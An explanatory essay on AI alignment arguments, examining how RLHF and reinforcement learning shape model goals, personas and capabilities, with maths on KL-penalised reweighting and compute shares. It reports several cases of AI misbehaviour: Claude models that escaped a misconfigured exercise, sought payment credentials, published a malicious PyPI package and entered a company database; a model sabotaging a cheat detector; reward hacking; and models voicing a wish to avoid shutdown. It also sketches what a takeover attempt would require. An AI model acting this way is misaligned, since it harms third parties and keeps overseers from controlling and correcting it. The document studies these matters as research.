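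A persona is a group of traits that go together, as in a fictional character. Personas can blur the distinction between broad goals and task-bound habits, because characters have ambitions. A model that played a power-hungry villain in every conversation would in effect have a broad goal.

The insecure-code experiment shows a persona, since the model's remarks about enslaving humanity weren't steps in a plan and its answers to different questions didn't serve a common goal. The sabotage in Anthropic's 2025 experiment comes closer to a broad goal, because a weaker detector would make it easier to cheat later. But a rule-breaking character might also sabotage a detector out of hostility, and the effect of giving the model permission to cheat suggests that such a character explains much of the behavior.

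Real incidents also provide evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find a piece of secret text, called a flag, on a fictional target. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. Registering an email address required a phone number, so the model tried to buy a number using credentials for online payment services, and it also went looking for cryptocurrency. Neither attempt worked, but it then came across a free email provider, opened an account on PyPI (a public repository of Python software), and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

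Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in the narrow pursuit of their tasks. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between copies and no attempt to avoid oversight. Mythos 5 tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

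Mythos 5 pursued a flag much as Russell's robot pursues coffee. It sought money, accounts and access because they would help with the task. Bostrom's argument predicts this even for a goal that lasts only as long as the task, and these runs took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. A task-bound goal was therefore enough to cause serious harm, but nothing in the assessment suggests that Mythos 5 was trying to keep the access for a later purpose.

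The recklessness looks like a broad trait, because it showed up in several models and in new exercises. In one recreated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic could not find a single cause in training for the biased reasoning, which appeared in some RL transcripts but did not become more common as training went on.

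There is therefore much more evidence for broad traits than for broad goals, perhaps partly because traits are easier to detect. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found no others as severe, but it was looking for models that had reached the internet. That search could have missed a model that had a long-term goal and was waiting to act on it.

### The evidence Cotra asked for

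In the *Appendices*, Cotra described a kind of experiment that would probably change her views a lot. Researchers would show that a pretrained model had some ability, such as recognizing the color red, and describe RL training that seemed to reward that ability, such as by rewarding the model for approaching red objects. They would then predict that the model would do some other specific thing instead, such as approach purple objects, because that was more natural for gradient descent, and show that the prediction was right. Cotra wanted to see this many times in different domains. In her view, anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way in which training falls short of the highest reward.

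None of the experiments above meets this standard. The CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of going for the coin, but running right earned full reward in training, so training had not fallen short. The network also started untrained, so it had no existing ability to ignore. Researchers did anticipate some of these failures before Langosco's team ran the experiments. Matthew Barnett suggested the game with keys and chests in 2019, and Evan Hubinger suggested the cheese maze in 2020. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the concept of goal misgeneralization doesn't let us predict whether training will produce the intended goal or a wrong one.

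The language-model results don't meet that standard either. Before publishing, Betley's team asked other researchers to judge a list of possible results, and they found the real one highly surprising. Anthropic's experiment with permission is a better example of people controlling how training generalizes, but that model still learned the cheating that its training rewarded.

Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many models finish RL without trying some cheats that would have been rewarded. This is closer to what Cotra had in mind, because the model doesn't use an ability that training would reward. To pass her test, someone would have to repeatedly and correctly predict which cheats a model would miss and what it would do instead.

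This is a lot to ask of Cotra's opponents. Suppose training could leave a model with any of 20 motives, all equally likely, and reward-seeking is one of them. A bet against reward-seeking would win 95% of the time, but a guess at the actual motive would be right only 5% of the time. So people can have good reason to doubt that a model will seek reward without being able to predict what it will do instead. To answer this, Cotra has to show that the motives aren't equally likely, which again depends on how much extra reward a model can get by exploiting mistaken ratings.

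Cotra doubted that experiments on 2022 models could settle much. She compared such experiments to aliens studying mice to find out whether humans were about to conquer the aliens' planet. Models in 2026 often recognize tests and reason about graders, so researchers can now run her experiment on something much closer to Alex. Højmark and colleagues' experiment with o3 is a step toward this, and its result supports Cotra's view.

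## Whether human-feedback training adds behavior or draws out what is already there

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of insecure code led it to recommend enslaving humanity, though none of the examples mentioned the idea. The model had presumably learned to write such statements in pretraining, and fine-tuning made them more likely. Reinforcement learning (RL) may often work the same way. Cotra and Ngo expected RL to push a model toward skills and goals that prediction alone was unlikely to produce. But if RL mostly draws out behavior that the model already produces occasionally, the text it learned from in pretraining may matter as much as what people reward.

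### What feedback changed in InstructGPT

InstructGPT provided the best evidence available in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The small model can hardly have contained more knowledge about the world than one over 100 times larger, so feedback must mainly have changed how it used the knowledge it already had.

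A good prompt achieved part of the effect of human-feedback training. Two members of the InstructGPT team each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time without the better prompt and 71% of the time with it.

Less than 4% of InstructGPT's training data was in languages other than English. Yet when asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments. InstructGPT was also more reliable at answering questions about computer code, which were rare in its training data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting. The InstructGPT team picked the prompts to illustrate the point and did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded.

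OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested thinking of human-feedback training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the training used so little computation compared with pretraining. The forum user Jozdien made a similar point when replying to rpglover64 (2023) in *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*. With a very simple prompt, base GPT-3 followed instructions for a few lines before repeating itself and inventing new questions.

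Feedback also left unwanted abilities in place. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as much when given no instruction, and much more when told to be toxic. Training had made it more likely to follow instructions, including instructions to write toxic text.

But feedback did more than improve access to what GPT-3 had already learned. When InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. The team suspected that its labelers had rewarded humility and that the reward model had been trained to do the same. Hedging is common in human writing, so the training didn't create it, but extended it to questions with obvious answers.

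InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. Mixing pretraining data into the RL stage reversed most of the decline, and worked better than strengthening the KL penalty. In April 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RLHF lowered the test scores of small models but left those of large models about the same or slightly higher. This suggests that a large model can learn to behave like an assistant without losing much of its other ability.

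### Reward as reweighting

The KL penalty in RLHF gives a mathematical reason to expect drawing out. For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of reply $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

We can now show why the best policy is the starting one reweighted by reward:

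$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. If we put this into the first equation, the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative, and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy for this objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps rather than a single reply.

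Suppose one kind of reply gets a reward 1 higher than all others, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of that reply by $e^5$, or about 148. If the starting model gives it 1% of the time, the trained model gives it about 60% of the time. If the starting model gives it once in a billion replies, the trained model gives it about once in seven million, which is still so rare that hardly anyone would see it.

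| Starting probability | After training with β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 6,700 | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 45,000 | 33% |

Training with a strong penalty can therefore make an uncommon behavior normal but can do little to make an extremely rare one common. This limit disappears if the penalty is weak, or if developers repeat the training several times, starting each round from the model produced by the previous one. Four rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ multiply the odds by $e^{20}$, as does one round at $\beta = 0.05$.

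These figures describe the policy that training aims for but may not reach. RL learns from replies the model produces, and a one-in-a-billion reply has only about a 1% chance of appearing in ten million attempts. Until it appears, no reward can strengthen it directly. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a network may be unable to represent the ideal probabilities. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, from 2023, adds that in practice explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early.

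Without a penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring reply every time, even if many others are nearly as good. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even with a perfect reward function. They conclude that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They also note that a developer can get the effect of an update without RL, for example by generating many replies and discarding the unacceptable ones. This supports Ngo's doubt that avoiding RL would by itself make models much safer, because filtering by score also favors whatever scores well.

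### A model that can play many characters

If human-feedback training reweights what a model already does, the result depends on what the model could do beforehand. The pseudonymous writer janus gave an influential account of this in September 2022. Earlier theorists had debated whether advanced AI would be an agent, an oracle that answers questions, or a genie that carries out commands. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, janus argued that GPT was none of these.

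In janus's terms, GPT is a simulator and the characters in its text are simulacra. The network is like the laws of physics, and a character is like a person who lives under them. The laws don't share that person's goals, and they apply equally to the person's enemies. Similarly, a model trained to predict text can portray an agent pursuing any goal, well or badly, without itself aiming for the agent to succeed.

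Critics thought the word "simulator" overstated what a model does. One pointed to documents that print a hash, a code computed from a text and practically impossible to reverse, followed by the text itself. The author had the text first, but a model reading in order would have to reverse the hash to predict the text, and simulating the author wouldn't help. A defender replied that the model simulates only the text as it unfolds, not the world behind it in detail. The claim about characters can still be true, because it requires only that a model can continue a text in the manner of many different people.

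Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) later applied this idea to assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. In their view, a user is in an important sense talking to a character in a story the AI is generating.

Selecting a character can still be dangerous, since a model that played a ruthless planner in every conversation would in effect have a broad goal. RL would have turned a character the model sometimes played into the one it always played, and Cotra's argument could apply in much the same way as if RL had created the agent from nothing.

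But the reweighting formula weakens one of her points. She argued that many motives would earn the same reward, so good behavior in training gave no reason to expect a benevolent one. Suppose a base model answers some question as an honest expert 10% of the time and as a schemer 0.01% of the time, and both give the same top-scoring answer. Training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the expert remains 1,000 times as likely as the schemer, a ratio the model learned from its pretraining text.

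Her worry returns if the raters make mistakes. If they wrongly give the schemer's answer 1 point more than the expert's, then at $\beta = 0.2$ the odds favoring the expert's answer to that question fall from 1,000:1 to about 7:1. In the ideal solution, other questions are unaffected because the formula applies to each prompt separately. But a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a character that scores well on wrongly rated questions may start to appear elsewhere. The insecure-code experiment showed how far such a change can spread.

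### What models said about being shut down

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which they used language models to write many test questions, then gave them to models that had gone through different amounts of RLHF. Models with more RLHF training expressed a greater desire to avoid being shut down, so RLHF seemed to produce the motive that Omohundro and Russell had warned about. These models also stated stronger political views, for example on gun rights and immigration.

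A drive for self-preservation would explain this result, but so would a change in the character the model plays. Feedback trains the model to answer consistently as an assistant with humanlike opinions, and people in books and on the web generally don't want to die. Science fiction also contains many computers that object to being switched off. A model that became better at staying in character would therefore express a wish to survive more often, even if it had no drive to do so.

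Stated wishes are also weak evidence because a model that answers "yes" when asked if it wants to survive gains nothing by its answer and, unlike Russell's coffee robot, does nothing to prevent a shutdown. A model that understood its situation and did want to survive would have good reason to say "no", so it isn't very reassuring that such statements later disappeared.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses a test that is somewhat closer to behavior. A user asks for advice on whether to shut down or replace an AI system, sometimes the model itself. The model fails if it argues against doing so with practical-sounding objections, such as sunk costs or the loss of institutional memory. Advice can influence a real decision, so this is better evidence than an answer about feelings. It is also harder to score, because replacing a working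 system often carries risks that an honest adviser would mention. A fairer test might compare the model's advice on replacing an AI system with its advice on replacing an ordinary database that has the same problems, to see whether it defends the AI more strongly.

Perez's study shows that feedback training can strengthen a tendency that nobody set out to reward. To learn whether the tendency amounts to a goal, researchers would have to test whether the model gives something up for it, such as part of its score on a task.

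### A collapse wrongly blamed on RLHF

Many people took another finding from late 2022 as evidence that RLHF turns a simulator into an agent. In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus reported that the answers of OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 had become strangely uniform. Asked "Are bugs real?", it replied almost every time that there was no one answer. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while the base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more common.

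The model also returned to the same endings after interruptions. When janus changed words in the middle of the answer about bugs, the text adapted to the change for a sentence or so, then usually reached the same conclusion, that each individual must decide. Raising the temperature didn't restore the base model's variety, because the other options became nonsense well before the favored answer stopped dominating. The model now looked to janus more like a coherent agent pursuing a goal than like a simulator.

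The original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, eleven days later. The error was easy to make, because OpenAI called the models it offered to customers InstructGPT and mentioned only in a footnote to its announcement that they used a "slightly different" training method. OpenAI later explained that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and the model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

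A follow-up test, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more of this behavior in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, whose answers were sometimes more varied than those of base models. The post's main example is therefore evidence about imitation of selected outputs. But the selection depended on human ratings, so the example doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause, because copying only top-rated answers favors what raters like, much as a reward does.

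Two shorter examples in *Mysteries of mode collapse* did involve RLHF. In one, a model overtrained to write highly rated summaries produced nearly all of them from a single crude template that included spelling mistakes. In the other, which Paul Christiano recalled from his time at OpenAI, a team accidentally overtrained a model to write text with positive sentiment. The model steered every story it was given toward a wedding party. At least once, it ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

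The model had learned about weddings in pretraining, since they are common in fiction. But no ordinary author turns every story into a wedding, and a base model would almost never do so over a long series of stories. RL made everything the model wrote lead to a wedding. This is about as close as a text generator of that period came to having a goal, and it happened because training had optimized for the reward far too strongly.

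### Reasoning models and their base models

In May 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta and several universities fine-tuned LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), a 65-billion-parameter model, on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no RL. In 43% of comparisons, people judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better. The team proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style to use with people.

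That conclusion was reasonable for chat assistants in 2023, but LIMA tested how much a few demonstrations could achieve, not how much a long course of RL could add. Laboratories soon began using RL to train models to reason. The improvement of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on competition math raised the question of whether it was learning to solve new problems or becoming more reliable on problems its base model could sometimes solve.

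Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. On a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 3.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

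Yue's team found that in math, programming and problems with images, RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when both had one or a few attempts, but fewer when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of science and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

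Lucky guesses could have produced these results, since a model given enough attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On one set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could have produced them itself.

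Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models more efficient without giving them new ways to reason. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions written by the much stronger R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given.

Simple reweighting can't explain all of this. In the formula, every correct solution gets the full reward, so its probability can only rise. An ideally reweighted model would never do worse than its base model on any problem, however many attempts both had. The real models no longer solved some problems that their base models had solved, so training had made some correct solutions less likely. Adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same and sharply reduced the share of problems solved within 128 attempts.

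The study has limits that matter for the forecasts. The models were small by industry standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and each task was a single question with no interaction. For programming and images, the starting models had already had instruction training, so those tests didn't compare RL with true base models. Yue's team left open whether much more RL would eventually overtake the base model, and suggested that agents learning from many rounds of interaction might find something new.

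Other researchers soon reported that longer training could add new abilities. In May 2025, a team at NVIDIA published ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"). The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on math, code, science and logic puzzles, periodically replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest version of the model being trained. On some puzzles, the trained model did well where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some math problems the starting model already handled well, RL narrowed the range it could solve, as Yue had found.

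Replacing the reference model is also what raised a one-in-a-billion reply to 33% in the reweighting example, so the two studies are largely compatible. A short course of RL mostly favors solutions that are already fairly common, while a long one can build on small gains until the model does things the starting model almost never did. NVIDIA's starting model had learned from R1's solutions, though, so some of the apparently new abilities may have come from R1.

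Later in 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using invented skills. They first taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, then used RL on problems that required combining two of them. The model learned to do this and could then handle longer combinations it had not practiced. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues, against Yue's title, that RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model when developers arrange the training problems as a curriculum.

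### Where drawing out becomes teaching

There is no sharp line between adding behavior and drawing it out, because a language model gives some tiny probability to nearly any text. Yue's team acknowledged this and argued that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a practical number. A reasonable test is whether the starting model can produce the behavior with a good prompt and a practical number of attempts. InstructGPT's French story passes this test easily, so RL drew it out. The model appears to have learned Yuan's longer combinations from RL.

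For long projects of the kind Cotra had in mind, drawing out steps a model can already perform can amount to teaching it the whole task. Suppose, for simplicity, that any wrong key ruins the program Alex typed in 2,000 keystrokes. A model that gets each key right 99% of the time would finish about twice in a billion attempts. At 99.9%, it would finish about 14% of the time. Training would have made each correct keystroke only slightly more likely, but the model would go from practically never completing the program to completing it regularly.

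The same may be true of a takeover attempt. Pretraining text contains many accounts of lying, copying software, earning money and hiding from guards, so a base model can already write a fair imitation of each. RL would have to train the model to carry them out in order, over days, for one purpose. Almost no text records anyone doing that from inside a company's servers, so the ability would probably have to come from practice.

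The distinction affects where developers should look for problems. If a bad character is fairly common in the base model, they can find it by sampling before RL begins, and can change the pretraining text to make it rarer. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about good AI systems for this reason. Sampling is much less useful for finding rare characters. If a character appears once in a billion replies, a sample of a million has only a 0.1% chance of including it, but a long enough RL run could still make it common if it earned more reward than the others.

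## The small share of compute spent on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) runs were still short in 2022. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a tiny fraction of the compute it had used for GPT-3. Some people therefore thought Cotra and Ngo were worrying about the wrong part of training. They reasoned that if a model learns almost everything by predicting text, its character should also come from the text, and arguments about reward-trained agents would apply only to the little it learns afterward.

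In 2022 and 2023 people made this objection mostly in passing remarks on forums, and careful statements of it from those years are hard to find. janus came close in *Simulators*, the September 2022 essay on GPT as a simulator, by suggesting that "self-supervised learning may create AGI or its foundation". (Self-supervised learning is a broader term for training by prediction, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.) But janus was writing about what prediction alone might produce, not about how developers divided their compute. Turner was more direct in *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* (2024). He thought it implausible that developers could keep scaling up networks, apply "pretraining + light RLHF" and end up with a schemer.

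Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made a fuller case in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). He argued that imitation, in which he includes pretraining, contributes far more to LLMs' capabilities than RL does, though he didn't deny that RL makes them much more useful.

### InstructGPT's share

Ouyang and colleagues gave the computation in petaflop/s-days. One of these is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. For the largest InstructGPT model, imitation of the contractors' answers took 4.9 and the RL stage took 60. Together they come to

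$$\frac{4.9 + 60}{3640} \approx 1.8\%$$

of pretraining. The RL stage alone comes to 1.6%, and even that is a little too high, because the team mixed some ordinary pretraining updates into it.

Much of the computation in RL also goes into generating and grading attempts rather than updating the model. *MiMo-V2.6*, a 2026 report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives a breakdown for the larger one. Generating attempts took 43.8% of the RL computation, grading them took 12.7%, and the training itself took the remaining 43.5%.

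But the OpenAI team gave its figures to show how much it had achieved with little compute. Human-feedback training had made the model more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would have. If a training stage's influence were proportional to its compute, a stage that used 1.8% as much as pretraining couldn't have done that.

### How much one episode can teach

Measuring information instead of compute makes the objection look stronger. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, did this in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Specifying one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of text. Most text is fairly predictable, and Ord estimated that a model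 learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit for an entire episode. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the reward is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to about 0.08 bits when the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, because failure is then expected.

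DeepSeek-R1 generated more than 10,000 tokens on a typical competition problem. At that length, the reward provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guessed that a model might generate a million tokens per attempt, in which case the reward would provide about 3 million times less information per token than pretraining.

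Xiaomi's training run had episodes of intermediate length. At each step, the larger model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 prompts, writing roughly 3 billion tokens. Pass-or-fail rewards for those attempts, about 25,000 of them, would have carried at most about 25,000 bits of information. Predicting 3 billion tokens of text would provide about 9 billion bits at Ord's rate.

Developers can get around the one-bit limit by using richer feedback. *LLM-as-a-Coach*, a July 2026 paper, calculates the theoretical maximum for three kinds: 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10, 16 bits for a score stored as a 16-bit number, and about 17,600 bits for 1,024 tokens of written comments. Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer numerical score. Written comments can carry more information, but a model that learns from them is no longer learning from reward alone.

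An episode can also provide no information. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 artificial problems about diagnosing failed AI training runs. In a pilot, imitating 1,200 correct solutions brought a model's score on the harder problems to 0.785, while 15 steps of RL on the base model left its score at about 0.31. The researchers then tried 60 steps of RL after imitation, which did not detectably improve the score on familiar kinds of problem and raised it by only a third of a percentage point on unfamiliar ones.

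The RL method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average. After imitation training, the model mostly repeated the same errors on every attempt, so no attempt was better than the others and there was probably little to reinforce. This was a small experiment with a short RL run, but the same thing can happen at any scale if a model is consistently wrong.

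### Why a few bits can matter

If pretraining has taught a model to play a million characters, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers could in principle determine which one it plays from then on, because twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of a million. Reinforcement learning could therefore add very little information to what the model learned in pretraining and still largely determine how it behaves.

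InstructGPT shows how little information developers may need. Suppose the contractors had ranked nine answers to each of the 33,000 prompts in the second stage of training. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so each ranking would hold at most 18.5 bits. All the rankings would hold about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. GPT-3 had learned from about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 900 billion bits at Ord's rate. The rankings and the written demonstrations were still enough to make people strongly prefer the new model's answers over GPT-3's.

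Byrnes suggested another measure, "bits of selection", which is how many times training doubles a model's chance of doing something. In his invented example, an untrained network has about one chance in $10^{100}$ of completing a task. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, and RL then raises it to 90%, so imitation contributes 322 bits and RL only 10.

This is a reasonable way to divide credit for a skill, but it works less well for goals. Imitation would get most of the credit for any goal, good or bad, that a model could pursue in fluent English, because imitation taught the model English. Yet all the information that distinguishes an honest assistant from a schemer could come from reinforcement learning, the last stage.

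One reader made a similar point in reply to Byrnes, arguing that a model's goals and ways of reasoning may take very little information to specify yet matter enormously for alignment, while knowing which pastry a particular bakery is famous for takes up information but has nothing to do with alignment. Byrnes mostly agreed, adding that pretraining also shapes goals. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, he wrote, and that expectation can turn into action once the model has tools.

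Another reader asked why companies would spend a fifth of their compute on something so inefficient. A company should shift spending between the two stages until an extra dollar buys about as much improvement in either. Others answered that pretraining teaches much that companies don't care about and has diminishing returns. One commenter estimated that ten times as much pretraining compute removes only about 11% of the remaining avoidable loss.

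Beren Millidge gave a fuller explanation two days later in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). RL often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. Millidge's hypothesis, which he called speculative, is that nearly all of the information in a reward concerns success at the task, while most of the information in text is irrelevant to it. RL can therefore help a lot when the model is already close to succeeding, but it couldn't teach a model English, which takes far too many bits. For the same reason, developers now often add a stage of "mid-training", in which the model predicts text resembling the tasks it will face in RL.

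Millidge assumed for the sake of argument that the reward measures exactly what developers want. Cotra starts from cases where it doesn't, and in those cases a precisely targeted reward signal would train a model to deceive just as efficiently.

People who doubted the risk arguments sometimes pointed out that human brains also seem to learn mostly by prediction, with a little reinforcement. The comparison is not very reassuring, because people pursue long-term goals and sometimes seize power.

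### Distance from the base model

KL divergence and changes in the weights measure the size of RL's effect on a model more directly than RL's share of compute does. A reader passed on to Byrnes a researcher's comment that training after pretraining generally changes little inside a model and leaves its predictions on pretraining data close to the base model's.

A small divergence on ordinary text is what we would expect even if RL had greatly changed how a model works as an agent, because the RL tasks give it little reason to change how it continues a recipe or a news article. The divergence can also be small for each token on the RL tasks themselves. Raising Alex's accuracy on each keystroke from 99% to 99.9% was enough to let it finish its 2,000-keystroke program regularly. If we count each keystroke as simply right or wrong, the divergence per keystroke is

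$$0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.01} \approx 0.0067$$

Over the whole program this adds up to about 13.5, or 19 bits.

RL's share of the changes to the weights is harder to interpret. Byrnes estimated that if RL used half of the training compute, it might provide 0.01% of the information and, unless the learning rates were very different, 0.01% of the changes to the weights. A commenter objected that the second figure doesn't follow from the first, since a single bit of reward can produce an update computed from thousands of tokens. Millidge also notes that a small change in a large model's weights can produce a large change in its behavior.

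Behavior is the measure that matters most for the forecasts, and very little training can change it a lot, as happened when GPT-4o was trained on insecure code. That result also supports part of the objection, because the persona behind the model's answers came from pretraining.

The small share does not reassure Byrnes. He thinks that models get a rough human decency from imitation and that RL gradually dilutes it. He expects that if a comparatively small amount of RL already makes models pursue scores ruthlessly some of the time, more of it will make them worse.

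### A forecast about heavier training

Cotra and Ngo were forecasting a recipe with far more reinforcement learning than InstructGPT had, so the small share of compute spent on reinforcement learning in 2022 showed only that developers had not yet used that recipe.

Turner accepted this distinction. A commenter asked him about training a capable model for an extremely long time on varied tasks, rewarding it for outcomes, until it learned to pursue goals in general. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea and wrote, "You train for agency, you might well get agency". He added that the agency might be broadly scoped, though he still didn't think disaster was the obvious result. The same commenter doubted that "light" still described the training of GPT-4 or Claude 3, which probably included a good deal of outcome-based RL on programming.

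The objection does affect when the danger should appear. Another commenter argued that if models trained mostly by imitation could do safety research at a human level, they could help with alignment before developers needed much RL. This would require developers to hold back on RL until then.

### How the share has grown

Developers used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning in the reasoning models that followed. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) collects several figures for these models, and *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) adds a disclosure by Cursor, which makes programming tools.

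| Model | Compute spent on RL | Source |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.6% of pretraining | Ouyang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero (January 2025) | 3.75% of pretraining | Khatri and colleagues |
| OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | More than 10 times as much as o1 | Khatri and colleagues |
| xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) | A similar increase over Grok 3 | Khatri and colleagues |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 (2026) | More than the base model's pretraining | Digital Applied |

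The increase from InstructGPT to R1-Zero may be smaller than it looks. The R1-Zero figure compares RL with pretraining by hours of chip time, and RL took 100,000 hours. Chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL because generating text uses them inefficiently. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed in RL and 15 to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, R1-Zero's RL would use about 1.9% as many operations as pretraining, which is close to InstructGPT's share.

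The big increases in RL compute came afterward. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), RL was still a small part of the total cost of training o1 and o3, even after RL compute rose tenfold between the two. A few months after o3, xAI said it had run Grok 4's RL at the scale of pretraining.

Composer 1.5 is the clearest case of RL overtaking pretraining, but it is a specialized coding model. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, concludes that the leading laboratories have made the same shift, but one company's disclosure doesn't show this. Estimates for the leading general models of 2026 are mostly guesses. Byrnes first recalled hearing that RL took more than half of training compute, then changed his estimate to 20% after a reader reported an AI model's guess based on public information. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model in October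 2026, but calculating RL's share would also require the cost of pretraining.

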